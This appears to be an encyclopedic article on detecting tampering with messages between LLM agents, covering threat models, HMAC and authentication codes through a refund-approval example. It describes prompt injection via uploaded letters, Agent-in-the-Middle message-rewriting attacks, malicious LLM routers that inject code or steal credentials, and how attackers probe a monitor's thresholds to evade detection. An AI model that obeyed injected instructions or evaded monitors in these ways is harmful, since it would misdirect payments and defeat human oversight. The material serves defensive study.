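# Detecting tampering with messages between software agents: message authentication and statistical detection

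## How software agents exchange messages and where a message can be altered

Tamper detection means noticing that a message changed between the sending program and the receiving program. Engineers have worked on this problem since computers first carried payments and orders over networks. It now also arises between software agents, which send each other requests, results and approvals, often with no person reading them. The receiving agent usually acts on whatever arrives.

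A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by observing its surroundings, choosing an action, taking it and checking the result. In most current agents, a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text, chooses the actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines such an agent by four abilities: it takes in input from its environment, keeps state over many turns, plans and executes sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or through messages to other agents. A tool is a function such as a database query, a shell command or a bank transfer. The model only produces text, and ordinary code around it finds the tool calls in that text and runs them. The model and this code together form an endpoint, the party that sends or receives a message.

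### Orchestrators, workers and a refund desk

Larger jobs go to several agents at once. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a common layout in which a central agent, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to general or specialised agents. These workers send back results, and a merging agent (sometimes the orchestrator itself) combines them into one answer. With five workers and a separate merging agent, a single job takes eleven messages: five tasks, five results and the combined answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that there can also be many layers, with sub-agents passing sub-tasks to one another. The merging agent receives only messages about the work, so it cannot tell on its own whether a message was altered or a worker produced a different result.

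Suppose a shop uses two agents to handle refund claims. A review agent examines each claim and sends a verdict, APPROVE or DENY, and an amount to a payments agent, which pays the approved claims. The message for claim 4417 might carry the verdict DENY, the amount $80 and an explanation that the receipt belongs to a different product. The messages pass through a relay, an intermediary that handles them in readable form, and this relay changes some of them.

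The verdict and the amount trigger an action. Code in the payments endpoint checks whether the verdict is APPROVE and, if so, passes the amount to the tool that moves money, so changing that one word costs the shop $80. An auditor or the payments agent's model may read the explanation. In older software, altering it would have been harmless because no code depended on it. But an LLM reads the whole message, so a relay that adds a line about the customer's new bank account may redirect the money even if it leaves the verdict and amount unchanged.

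Coding agents act on messages even more directly. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the agent executes whatever version of the model's tool call arrives. On a developer's machine, that call runs with the developer's authority. To exploit this, a relay between the model and the agent need only replace one package name in an install command with the name of a malicious look-alike. The altered call is still correctly formatted, so it passes a format check.

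### The path of one message

The review agent's model writes its verdict on claim 4417, and the surrounding program packs it into a structured message and sends it to a gateway, a server that checks the sender's credentials, picks the destination and usually keeps a log. The gateway forwards the message to a queue, which stores it until the payments agent is ready, which may take a second or a few days. Many systems also save a copy to a history, which agents reload when a later task needs the context.

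| Place | What happens there | Who can read and change the message |
|---|---|---|
| Review endpoint | The model writes the verdict, the program packs and sends it | The sender, who has not yet released it |
| Connection to the gateway | Encrypted bytes travel | Nobody outside the two ends |
| Gateway | The server decrypts, checks, routes and logs | Its operator, and anyone who has broken into it |
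| Connection to the queue | Encrypted bytes travel | Nobody outside the two ends |
| Queue | The message waits | The queue's operator, and anyone with equivalent access |
| Stored history | A copy stays for days or months | Anyone with permission to write to the store |
| Payments endpoint | The program reads the fields, the model reads the text | The receiver |

Someone can also alter a message in the stored history, which is easy to overlook. Editing a record there counts as tampering even though nothing is in transit, because the review agent had already sent the message. If someone changes claim 4417 to approved, a payments agent that reloads the history next week to reissue failed refunds will treat the claim as approved.

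A relay can also tamper with the exchange without editing the text of any message. It can insert an approval for a claim that nobody reviewed, or replay last month's genuine approval to trigger a second payment. It can deliver a correction before the verdict it corrects. It can also remove a denial, which leads to a refund if the shop automatically refunds claims that get no answer within a week.

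### Why encrypted connections leave a gap

Connections like these commonly use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The two ends first agree on new keys, then use them to encrypt the data they exchange and check it for changes. Someone with access to the cable can't read claim 4417 or alter it without being detected. But TLS protects the claim only on that one connection, between the machine that encrypts it and the machine that decrypts it.

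In the refund system, the gateway decrypts the review agent's message because it must read the contents to route it. The review agent connects to the gateway intentionally, and the gateway then opens a second TLS connection to the queue. Even when both connections work correctly, the verdict sits in the gateway's memory as plain text between them. TLS lets the payments agent verify that the bytes it fetched came unchanged from the queue, but not that they match what the review agent wrote.

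The internet standard *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) specifies how to attach signatures or authentication codes directly to parts of a web message. An earlier draft, which Backman edited, explains that this is needed because TLS cannot guarantee integrity from end to end when the path consists of several independent TLS connections, for example where a gateway ends the encryption.

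Many agents call their model through an LLM router, which accepts their requests and forwards them to one of several model providers, so that the user needs only one account. The router ends the agent's TLS session and opens a separate one to the provider. As Xie and colleagues point out, this makes prompts, tool calls and any credentials in the traffic readable inside the router. The agent cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. A request may also cross several routers, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, and the client typically configures only the first and cannot see the rest. Xie and colleagues propose moving the decryption into a hardware enclave, a part of the processor that the router's operator can neither read nor modify. Removing the operator's access to messages would leave less tampering to detect.

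### A changed message and a bad sender

A wrong verdict can reach the payments agent even if nobody tampers with the message. The review agent may misread a blurred receipt. A claimant may deceive it by hiding an instruction to approve in an uploaded letter, or someone may have taken over the agent and made it approve claims from friends. In each case, the message arrives exactly as the review agent sent it, so comparing the sent and received versions shows no difference.

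He, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* that earlier attacks on groups of LLM agents largely turned an agent malicious or fed it hostile input. Their own attack, Agent-in-the-Middle, leaves every agent unchanged and interferes only with the messages that one of them receives.

### Altered messages in experiments and in use

He and colleagues tested the attack on two multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with the agents arranged in a chain, a tree, a fully connected group or a random network. The attacker tried to make the system either refuse to work or produce one specific unwanted output. The attack success rate, the share of tasks in which the attacker achieved its goal, ranged from 40.7 to 99.3 percent and exceeded 70 percent in 50 of the 64 combinations tested.

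The arrangement mattered most on multiple-choice questions in biology and physics. An attacker trying to produce a specific wrong answer succeeded in 77 to 93 percent of tasks when the agents formed a chain, and in 41 to 73 percent in other arrangements. A plausible reason is that an agent in a chain receives messages from only one other agent, so no second message contradicts the altered one. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

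In that experiment, the attacker already had a place on the path. To find out whether real intermediaries abuse that position, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, examined 428 LLM routers, 28 bought from online storefronts and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. Seventeen routers used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one used a planted private key to drain cryptocurrency. Using a stolen credential is not tampering, but it shows that someone with access to the router was searching its traffic.

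Nine in 428 is about 2 percent. The sample leans toward cheap and free services, so the figure is weak evidence about the gateways that large companies run for themselves. It may also be too low for the sampled services, because two routers used triggers to evade detection, and a router that misbehaves only on certain requests can pass a test that doesn't include those requests.

A router can also be compromised when its operator is honest. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a software package for running such routers, appeared on a public package index and stole credentials and wallets. Liu and colleagues also set up weakly configured decoys, which exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions the agent was already running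 autonomously, so it would probably have executed an altered command without human approval.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, found less evidence of tampering. It screened 3,332 responses and confirmed no injected content. Four relays returned tool calls that the request had explicitly disabled, but none did so in a second round 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) than the official service did for identical requests. The surplus could come from hidden text added by the relay or from different accounting, and the client cannot tell which.

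The two measurements are compatible. Wu and colleagues sent harmless standalone requests, which may not set off an attack triggered only by credentials, tools or a long conversation. Chance could also explain the difference. If 9 in 428 were the true rate, a random sample of 20 routers would contain no injecting router about two times in three.

These routers stand between an agent and its model. Messages between two agents can be altered in the same way, though the rates may differ, and the evidence comes more from expert judgement than from counts. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included the problem in its first list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The list calls it ASI07, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". Sotiropoulos later wrote that the category covers exchanges that lack encryption,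 authentication or a check on meaning, which allows "message tampering, replay, or goal manipulation". Sotiropoulos adds that plans and results travel over internal message channels with no integrity check and no proof of who sent them. The 2025 announcement states that spoofed messages have misdirected entire clusters of agents. It names an incident for six of the other nine categories but none for this one.

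### Hashes, keys and false alarms

A hash function computes a fixed-length number, called a hash, from text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing DENY to APPROVE gives one that looks unrelated. A hash alone does not reveal tampering by the relay, which can change the message and compute a new hash to match. However, the review agent and the payments agent can share a secret key, a long random number that nobody else has. If the hash depends on both the key and the message, the relay cannot work out the correct hash for its altered version.

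A receiver without a key has to judge a message by how it compares with usual messages. For example, the shop may rarely approve a $900 refund, or the review agent may never explain a verdict in this tone. Sometimes the receiver will flag a message that nobody altered, which is a false alarm. If 10,000 unaltered refund messages arrive in a day and the detector flags 1 percent of them, the shop has about 100 false alarms to check, and if tampering is rare, it will be hard to find among them.

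In message authentication, the sender attaches to each message a tag or signature that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag or signature fails verification. In statistical detection, the receiver, or a monitor alongside it, compares each message with what the sender normally sends and flags any that look unusual.

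## What the attacker is assumed to know and control

A tag check or a detector that stops one attacker may do nothing against another. A relay in the refund system can rewrite a verdict but does not have the review agent's secret key, while someone who has taken over the review agent can use that key and doesn't need to rewrite anything. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that people called signature schemes secure without specifying against what kind of attack, so an unforeseen attack could still break them. Security researchers therefore write down a threat model, a list of what the attacker can see, do and know, before they claim that a defence works.

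### The Dolev-Yao attacker

Analyses of network protocols still commonly start from the attacker described in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983). Public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for a user but only that user can decrypt it, already protected against people who only listened. Dolev and Yao considered an attacker that also interferes. It obtains every message on the network and can stop it, replace it or resend it later. It is also a legitimate user, so it can start conversations with others and receive messages from them. It cannot decrypt a message without the right private key, and it cannot alter the directory of public keys.

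In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, Alice encrypts a secret for Bob and sends it with her name attached. Bob decrypts it, encrypts it again for whoever the message names as its sender, and returns it as confirmation. The attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with its own and forwards the encrypted part unchanged. Bob then encrypts the secret for the attacker, who can read it without breaking any encryption. Dolev and Yao proved that putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text repairs the protocol. But adding another layer of encryption to the repaired version makes it breakable again.

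This model does not account for computing time. Encryption and decryption are symbols that cancel when the keys match, and the attacker can combine its available operations in any order, any number of times. It cannot guess a key or exploit a flaw in a cipher, because the model does not include those operations. The corresponding assumption for tags is that nobody can compute a valid tag without the key.

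Dolev and Yao were concerned with keeping a message secret, but later researchers have used the same attacker model to study changes to messages. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) applies the model to four protocols that agents use to make payments. In that paper, the attacker can also open several sessions at once and reuse any credential it has obtained. The agent is also untrusted, because it may pick the wrong service, change a parameter or repeat a request. In the refund system, this would mean assuming that the payments agent may pay claim 4417 twice with no attacker involved.

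*AgentRFC* (2026) adds three attacker powers that matter for language-model agents. The attacker can hide instructions in a tool's output, advertise a tool or agent as having more permissions than it does, and pass on delegated authority beyond its original scope. Hidden instructions fit Dolev and Yao's 1983 model least well, because its users answer messages by a fixed rule, while a language model's response to a given text is probabilistic.

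### Relays and routes

The threat model in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) includes a network attacker who can intercept and replay messages but cannot forge TLS. That limit restricts an attacker between the review agent and the gateway, but not the gateway itself, which is one end of the TLS connection and so doesn't need to forge anything.

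*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) describes the authorized relay as able to read, modify, drop, delay and replay any message that passes through it. The relay knows the protocol, the hash function and the canonicalization rule, which turns each message into one fixed sequence of bytes. It cannot read or change traffic that does not pass through it.

Lun and colleagues use this last limit by sending each message over k routes, where a route may be a separate gateway, message broker, network path or cloud region. The attacker controls c of them and can coordinate them, for example by delivering the same false approval on each. Their majority check depends on the assumption that c is less than half of k. c can be larger than the number of break-ins. If the review agent uses five gateways and an attacker breaks into two independent ones, c is 2. But if one cloud provider runs all five,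 a single break-in at that provider makes c equal to 5.

The attacker that He and colleagues tested could reach only one agent's incoming messages, so it was weaker than most real relays would be. It knew the agents' task but not which agents talked to each other or which models they ran on. Its high success rates suggest that hiding the layout of a multi-agent system offers little protection. A real gateway can learn much of that layout by watching the traffic for a few weeks.

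### Stored history and senders with valid keys

A relay has to act while a message is passing through, but someone who can write to the stored history can read months of records before choosing which one to change. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) studies such an attacker, who gets in through a compromised database, compromised middleware or a memory that several agents share. The attacker knows how the integrity checks work but does not have their keys. The paper cites a study of 17 chatbot plug-ins, used by over ten thousand websites in total, which found that eight sent conversation histories with no protection against changes.

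Their threat model also assumes that the attacker cannot write to the separate store that holds the hashes of earlier states, and that the component recording those hashes is honest. The separation matters because if a shop kept its refund history and the hashes in one database, an intruder with write access could change both.

The compromised sender has a valid key or can at least use one. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes an agent that was malicious when it joined or that an attacker took over later, for instance with hidden instructions. The agent can send any message, ignore a task or delay it. It sees the user's original task, the other agents' advertised abilities and the intermediate results that reach it, but it does not see messages between other agents and cannot forge messages in their names.

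What an attacker can do depends on whether they can copy a key or only cause it to be used. A claimant who hides an instruction in an uploaded letter never sees the review agent's key, but the program around the model will tag whatever the model writes, including anything the instruction causes it to write. Someone who breaks into the machine may copy the key and keep tagging messages from elsewhere after the shop has repaired the agent. With a copied key, a relay can also attach valid tags to messages it has altered.

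| Attacker | What it can read | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolev-Yao attacker | All network traffic, though encrypted parts only with the right key | Change, insert, drop, delay, reorder and replay messages; take part as an ordinary user | Break the cryptography or obtain another user's secret key |
| Authorized relay | Every message that passes through it, in plain text | Change, insert, drop, delay, reorder and replay those messages | Touch traffic elsewhere or use an endpoint's key |
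| Attacker on c of k routes | Messages on its c routes | Everything a relay can do, coordinated across the c routes | Touch the other k − c routes |
| Storage attacker | The records in the store | Edit, add or delete records, or put back old versions | Use the keys or write to separately stored hashes |
| Compromised sender | Messages that reach its own endpoint | Send any message with a valid tag; withhold or delay messages | Tag messages as another agent |

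### The forgery game

Cryptographers define the security of a MAC through a game that an attacker should almost never win. Bellare and Rogaway's *Message Authentication* describes the game for a sender and a receiver who share a key. In the refund system, it would run as follows.

1. The review endpoint and the payments endpoint share a random key. The attacker knows the tagging algorithm but not the key.
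2. The attacker chooses a message and receives its tag. It may study that tag before choosing the next message, and it collects up to q<sub>s</sub> tags in this way.
3. At any point the attacker can submit a message with a tag of its own making and learn whether the payments endpoint would accept the pair. It has q<sub>v</sub> such attempts.
4. The attacker wins if the endpoint accepts a message for which the attacker had not already obtained a tag.

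The attacker's advantage is its probability of winning, taken over the random choice of key and any random choices of its own. The advantage can't be zero, since a guessed tag is occasionally right. A MAC is secure if the advantage stays tiny for every attacker with realistic computing time and realistic values of q<sub>s</sub> and q<sub>v</sub>. Cryptographers call this property existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack.

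"Existential" means that any new message counts as a forgery, even a meaningless string that the payments agent would discard. Bellare and Rogaway defend this strict definition because the designer of a MAC does not know how each application will format or interpret its messages. Goldwasser and colleagues rank the possible results of an attack on signatures from most to least severe: recovering the secret key, signing any message at will, signing one message chosen in advance, and signing at least one message, whatever it is. A scheme that prevents the last result also prevents the other three.

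The attacker is assumed to choose which messages get tags. Real attackers often have part of this power, though one that could obtain any tag it liked would not need to forge any. Bellare and Rogaway give the example of a sender that tags and forwards messages from third parties, any of whom may be hostile. In the refund system, a claimant's letter shapes the explanation that the review agent writes, so the claimant partly controls what the agent tags.

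A signature scheme that Rabin proposed in 1979 shows how much it can matter whether the attacker chooses the messages that get signed. The signer publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes, and signs a message by finding a square root of it modulo n, which is a number whose square leaves the same remainder as the message when divided by n. Forging a signature on a given message is as hard as factoring n for an attacker who only sees signed messages, but an attacker who chooses what the signer signs can recover the primes.

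If n = 77, the attacker can pick 10, square it to get 100, and ask for a signature on 23, the remainder after dividing by 77. Four numbers have squares that leave this remainder (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the signer does not know which one the attacker picked. If the signer returns 45, the attacker adds 10 to get 55. The largest number that divides both 55 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes. Returning 32 would also reveal a prime, but returning 10 or 67 would not, so each attempt succeeds about half the time.

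The attacker does not win by replaying a genuine message, although Bellare and Rogaway agree that in practice this should usually count as a win. They leave replay out because a receiver that keeps no record of earlier messages must accept the same message and tag again, and because designers can add protection against replay separately.

The game limits the attacker's computing power because an attacker with unlimited time could try every possible key against the tags it has seen. The number of forgery attempts, q<sub>v</sub>, depends more on the system. If the payments endpoint closes the connection after one bad tag, q<sub>v</sub> is effectively 1. If it ignores bad tags and visibly reacts to good ones, the attacker can keep trying. Bellare and Rogaway suggest that forgery should usually stay impractical even when q<sub>v</sub> is large and the attacker has collected up to 2<sup>50</sup>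 tags. The game for digital signatures is nearly the same, except that the attacker also has the public key and can check its attempts itself.

### The evasion game

If the detector has no key, the attacker has the more practical aim of damaging the task without setting off an alarm. Papers formalize this setting differently. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a function Φ to score how well a group of agents completes its task. The attacker maximizes the drop in Φ from the untouched run to the altered run, subject to the constraint that the detector flags none of the altered messages.

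Their detector is a language model that checks whether a message fits its sender, whether it is relevant to the task and whether it contains anything malicious. The formula sets no limit on false alarms, so a detector that flagged every message would defeat every attacker and make the system useless. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) includes such a limit. Its detector catches as many abnormal messages as possible while keeping the false-positive rate, the share of normal messages it flags, at or below a fixed value α. Combining the two formulations gives a game that fits the refund system.

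1. The shop tunes its detector on untouched messages so that it flags at most a share α of them, say 1 percent.
2. The attacker intercepts a message and may replace it with another.
3. The detector sees only the version that arrives, and flags it or lets it through.
4. The payments agent acts on whatever gets through. The attacker scores the resulting damage but loses if the detector flags a message that it altered.

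Hu and colleagues relax the rule in the last step. Their attacker sits between the detector and a user who may be normal or abnormal, and it tries to make an abnormal user's messages pass as normal. It weighs the chance of detection against a penalty that grows the more it distorts the messages. In the refund system, the penalty could represent lost profit, since an attacker that cuts a $900 theft to $80 to avoid notice earns less.

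The attacker in this model knows the distributions of normal and abnormal messages, the detector's objective, and the value of α. It can choose any distribution for the messages it sends on, with no limit on computation. Hu and colleagues consider one detector that does not account for the attacker and treats each message as the user's own, and another that adjusts its decisions to allow for interference.

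Real attackers may know less. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance, distinguishes a static attacker from an adaptive one. The static attacker can use the agent but does not know the monitor's thresholds. The adaptive attacker knows the thresholds and the policy the monitor compares decisions with, and optimizes its attack against both. Neither can change the monitor's code or settings.

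Suppose the refund detector flags any approval above $500. An attacker who knows this can turn denials into approvals of up to $500 without being flagged, while one who doesn't might try $600 and get caught. An attacker who cannot test messages against the detector first risks being flagged even when imitating normal messages perfectly, because the detector also flags 1 percent of normal messages. If each message has an independent 1 percent chance of being flagged, the chance that 100 altered messages all get through is about 37 percent.

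Both Hu and colleagues and Giovanny and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design. An attacker who knows the whole design still lacks the key in the forgery game, but may already know everything it needs in the evasion game. The shop can try to keep the threshold secret, but an attacker may be able to work it out by making small changes and watching which refunds go through.

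### Two questions about one refund

The forgery game tests whether the review agent used its key to tag exactly these bytes, while the evasion game tests whether a message like this one would be normal. The same message can pass one test and fail the other.

| What reaches the payments agent | Did the review agent tag these bytes? | Does the message look normal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 4417 with DENY changed to APPROVE, $80, old tag attached | No | Yes |
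| A genuine approval for $900 | Yes | No |
| A meaningless string with a valid tag that the attacker computed | No | No |
| A replay of last month's genuine $80 approval | Yes | Yes |
| An $80 approval for a friend, sent by a compromised review agent | Yes | Yes |

When the relay alters claim 4417, it wins the evasion game because the shop loses $80 and an $80 approval looks ordinary. It doesn't win the forgery game, because the old tag was computed for the denial. The meaningless string wins the forgery game, which would concern the designer of the MAC, but it loses the evasion game because it causes no payment and any sensible detector would flag it.

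Some damage counts as a win in neither game. If a relay removes the denial of claim 4417, there is no message to check, and the shop refunds the claim under its rule for unanswered claims. A relay can also garble every verdict, so that the payments agent rejects them all and refunds stop. *ConfGuard* treats a similar outcome as a second goal for the attacker, who may be unable to reverse a maintenance decision but can still force the agent to hand it to a human.

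## How a secret key exposes an altered message

A relay that changes a message can also recompute a plain hash. A toy hash small enough to work out by hand shows this. The hash starts at 0. For each number in the message, it adds the number to the running value, squares the sum, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,009. The message for claim 4417 becomes three numbers: 4417, 0 for DENY (1 would mean APPROVE), and 80 for the amount.

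The running value goes from 0 to 874, then 63, then 269, so the review agent sends the denial with the hash 269. The relay changes the 0 in the message to a 1, runs the same steps, gets 741, and forwards the approval with that hash. The payments agent hashes what it received, also gets 741, and finds nothing wrong. Using a real hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes, would not prevent this.

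Anyone can also use an unkeyed hash to test guesses about a message they have never seen. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on a case from late 2026. A cryptocurrency executive posted the hash of an unreleased paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Someone recovered the title with the help of two AI models, essentially by trying every plausible wording.

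A plain hash exposes changes if the receiver gets the hash by a route that the attacker cannot alter. For example, a software publisher can post a file's hash on its own website while other companies distribute the file. The refund system has no such route, because the hash travels through the same relay as the message.

### How HMAC mixes in the key

Suppose the two endpoints share a secret key that the relay does not have. The obvious way to make a tag with it is to hash the key followed by the message. With the toy hash and the key 200, a genuine $80 approval of claim 4417 gets the tag 394.

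The relay can't work out the key from this tag, but it can still compute a valid tag for a longer message, because 394 is the running value after the last part of the original. It appends 900, adds 394 and 900, squares the sum, and takes the remainder. The result, 505, is a valid tag for the message 4417, 1, 80, 900. If the payments agent treats the last number as a corrected amount, it pays $900.

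Cryptographers call this a length-extension attack. It also works on SHA-256, because that function's output is its entire internal state after the last block of input. The relay then has to put padding bytes between the original text and the addition, but a language model reading the message might well ignore them.

Mihir Bellare, Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk designed HMAC in 1996 to build a secure MAC from hash functions of this type. HMAC uses the hash function H twice:

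HMAC(K, m) = H( (K′ ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )

- K′ is the key K, filled up with zeros to the length of one input block of the hash function, which is 64 bytes for SHA-256. If the key is longer than a block, HMAC hashes it first.
- The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. The symbol ‖ joins two strings end to end.
- ipad and opad are fixed, public strings. Each repeats one byte, with the value 54 in ipad and 92 in opad. They turn the one key into two different blocks, so that the two hashes start differently.
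- The inner hash condenses the key and the whole message into a short value. The outer hash combines that value with the key again and produces the tag.

The outer hash blocks length extension. The relay would need the inner hash's result to continue that hash, but the result never leaves the endpoints. The relay could continue the outer hash from the tag, but this would not produce a valid tag for any message, because the input to the outer hash always has the same length.

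With the toy hash and the key 200, the two key blocks are 200 ⊕ 54 = 254 and 200 ⊕ 92 = 148. Each row of the table gives the running value after the hash processes one more number.

| Number added | Denial, $80 | Approval, $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner key block, 254 | 949 | 949 |
| Claim, 4417 | 123 | 123 |
| Verdict, 0 or 1 | 1003 | 241 |
| Amount, 80 | 431 | 123 |
| Outer key block, 148 (starting again from 0) | 715 | 715 |
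| Result of the inner hash, 431 or 123 | **607** | **989** |

The review endpoint sends the denial with the tag 607. The relay changes the verdict to APPROVE and has to attach some tag. If it leaves 607 in place, the payments endpoint computes 989 from the message it received and rejects the message because the tags differ. To get the approval accepted, the relay would have to attach 989, which it can't compute without the key.

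The toy version gives no real protection, since there are fewer than 1,009 possible tags and only 256 one-byte keys. With SHA-256 the procedure is the same, but the tag has 256 bits. Designers often keep only the first 128 bits to save space.

### How likely a forgery is

Cryptographers argue that HMAC is secure by comparing it with an ideal that nobody could build, in which the two endpoints share an enormous table listing an independently chosen random t-bit tag for every possible message. Even if the relay had seen the tags of a million messages, it could not use them to predict the tag of a new one. All 2<sup>t</sup> tags would be equally likely, so one guess would be right with probability 1/2<sup>t</sup>, and at least one of q guesses would be right with probability at most q/2<sup>t</sup>.

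HMAC replaces the table with a formula and a short key. Cryptographers assume that nobody without the key can tell the formula's output from the table's. A function with this property is a pseudorandom function. Let ε be the largest advantage that an attacker with realistic computing power can have in telling the two apart. In the forgery game, the attacker's chance of success is then

P(forgery) ≤ q/2<sup>t</sup> + ε.

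The second term comes from using a forging program to tell HMAC from the random table. Suppose a program forged HMAC tags much more often than q/2<sup>t</sup>. Someone could run it against an unknown function that is either HMAC with a random key or the random table. Frequent forgeries would point to HMAC, because no program can forge tags for the table with probability greater than q/2<sup>t</sup>. By assumption, nobody can distinguish the two with an advantage greater than ε, so the probability of forging an HMAC tag can exceed q/2<sup>t</sup> by at most ε.

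Suppose the relay makes a million attempts. With a 32-bit tag, q/2<sup>t</sup> is 1,000,000 divided by about 4.3 billion, or 0.023 percent. With a 128-bit tag, it is about 3 in 10<sup>33</sup>. At a thousand attempts per second, the relay would try every 32-bit tag in 50 days, but would need about 10<sup>28</sup> years to try every 128-bit tag. A short tag can be acceptable if the payments endpoint stops accepting messages after a few failures, but the longer one adds only 12 bytes per message.

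Nobody has proved that ε is tiny for HMAC with SHA-256, but cryptographers believe it is, because decades of attempts to attack the function have failed. ε also has to include the chance that the relay guesses the key, since the relay can test guesses on its own computers against one genuine message and its tag. Guessing a random 256-bit key this way is infeasible. But if someone at the shop picked eight lowercase letters as the key, there would be only about 209 billion possibilities, and a machine testing a billion per second would try them all in about three and a half minutes.

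The bound depends on the number of attempts, the length of the tag and the strength of the function, not on how plausible the altered message is. A relay that has read every refund message for a year might write an approval that no auditor would question, but its chance of finding the right tag is no better than if it had sent random letters. The same limit applies whether it changes one character or replaces the whole message. The shop therefore doesn't need to know what normal refund messages look like, or update the check when a new model changes the tone of the review agent's explanations.

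False alarms also have a different cause here than in a statistical detector. The same bytes and the same key always give the same tag, so an unusual but genuine $900 approval passes. The endpoint rejects a genuine message only if something harmless has changed its bytes, such as a gateway rearranging the fields.

### Tags that even unlimited computing power cannot forge

Some authentication schemes need no assumption like the one about ε. Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane introduced these schemes, now called authentication codes, in 1974, and Simmons later gave them a formal theory (Liu and Mahdavifar, 2026, *Code-Based Message Authentication with Statistical Guarantees via Coordinate Selection and Masking*). The attacker may have unlimited computing power and know everything about the scheme except the key. In an impersonation attack, it sends a message and a tag before seeing any genuine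 ones. In a substitution attack, it intercepts a genuine message and its tag and tries to replace them with a different message and a matching tag.

A simple code of this type needs only multiplication and addition. Let the message be a number m below 1,009, where 80 means a denial of $80 and 580 means an approval of $80. The key is two random numbers a and b, also below 1,009, and the tag is the remainder when a·m + b is divided by 1,009. If a = 321 and b = 700, the denial gets the tag 146.

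The relay has seen the message 80 with its tag, 146, and needs the tag for 580. It can list the 1,009 keys that fit what it has seen, because for each possible a, exactly one b gives 80 the tag 146. Each of these keys gives a different tag for 580. All 1,009 possible tags, including the correct one, 215, are therefore equally likely, and more computing power does not help the relay choose among them.

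Both parts of the key are necessary. If the tag were just m + b, an impersonator would still have only a 1 in 1,009 chance of success, because b is random. But a relay that saw the denial and its tag could add 500 to each and always produce a valid approval. Liu and Mahdavifar found a subtler form of this problem in one of their own codes, which builds the tag from selected bits of an error-correcting code. Reordering the positions of those bits changed the chance of a successful substitution by more than a factor of 1,000, while the chance of a successful impersonation stayed as low as possible.

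### What this guarantee costs in key material

Simmons proved that a limited key can give only limited protection, and Lai, El Gamal and Poor (2008), in *Authentication over Noisy Channels*, summarize the result. Let H(K) be the entropy of the key K, which for a uniformly random key is its length in bits. Let W be what the sender transmits, meaning the message with its tag. I(K;W) is the number of bits of information that W gives away about the key, and H(K|W) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The attacker's chances of success are then at least

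P(impersonation) ≥ 2<sup>−I(K;W)</sup> and P(substitution) ≥ 2<sup>−H(K|W)</sup>.

The two exponents, I(K;W) and H(K|W), add up to H(K), so for a fixed H(K), raising one lowers the other. To keep impersonators out, a genuine message has to contain evidence that its sender knows the key, but that evidence reveals part of the key, and the revealed part no longer protects against substitution. The best defense splits H(K) equally between the two exponents, so an attacker who picks the more promising attack succeeds with probability at least 2<sup>−H(K)/2</sup>.

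The code a·m + b reaches this limit exactly. It has 1,009² possible keys, and either attack has a 1 in 1,009 chance of succeeding.

Tag length sets another limit. Liu and Mahdavifar note that with a t-bit tag, each attack has a success probability of at least 2<sup>−t</sup>. Paterson and Stinson (2019), in *On the equivalence of authentication codes and robust (2, 2)-threshold schemes*, give a version that depends only on counting. If the sender has k possible messages and can transmit v possible strings, an impersonator succeeds with probability at least k/v. For any one key, at least k of the v strings must be valid, so the receiver can only catch forgeries if most strings are invalid.

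The endpoints need at least 256 bits of key to limit the attacker to a 2<sup>−128</sup> chance of success on a single message. An HMAC key of that length can authenticate millions of messages, but here the endpoints cannot simply reuse the key. If the relay sees two messages tagged with the same a and b, it has two equations for two unknowns. From the message-tag pairs (80, 146) and (580, 215), it gets 500a = 69 modulo 1,009, so a = 321 and b = 700. It can then compute a valid tag for any message.

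Wegman and Carter found a way to reuse most of the key, which *Key recycling in authentication* (Portmann, 2012) analyses. The sender keeps the same secret hash function for every message but hides each result with a one-time pad, a random string used only once. In the small example, this means keeping a and picking a new random b for each message, so the tags alone reveal nothing about a.

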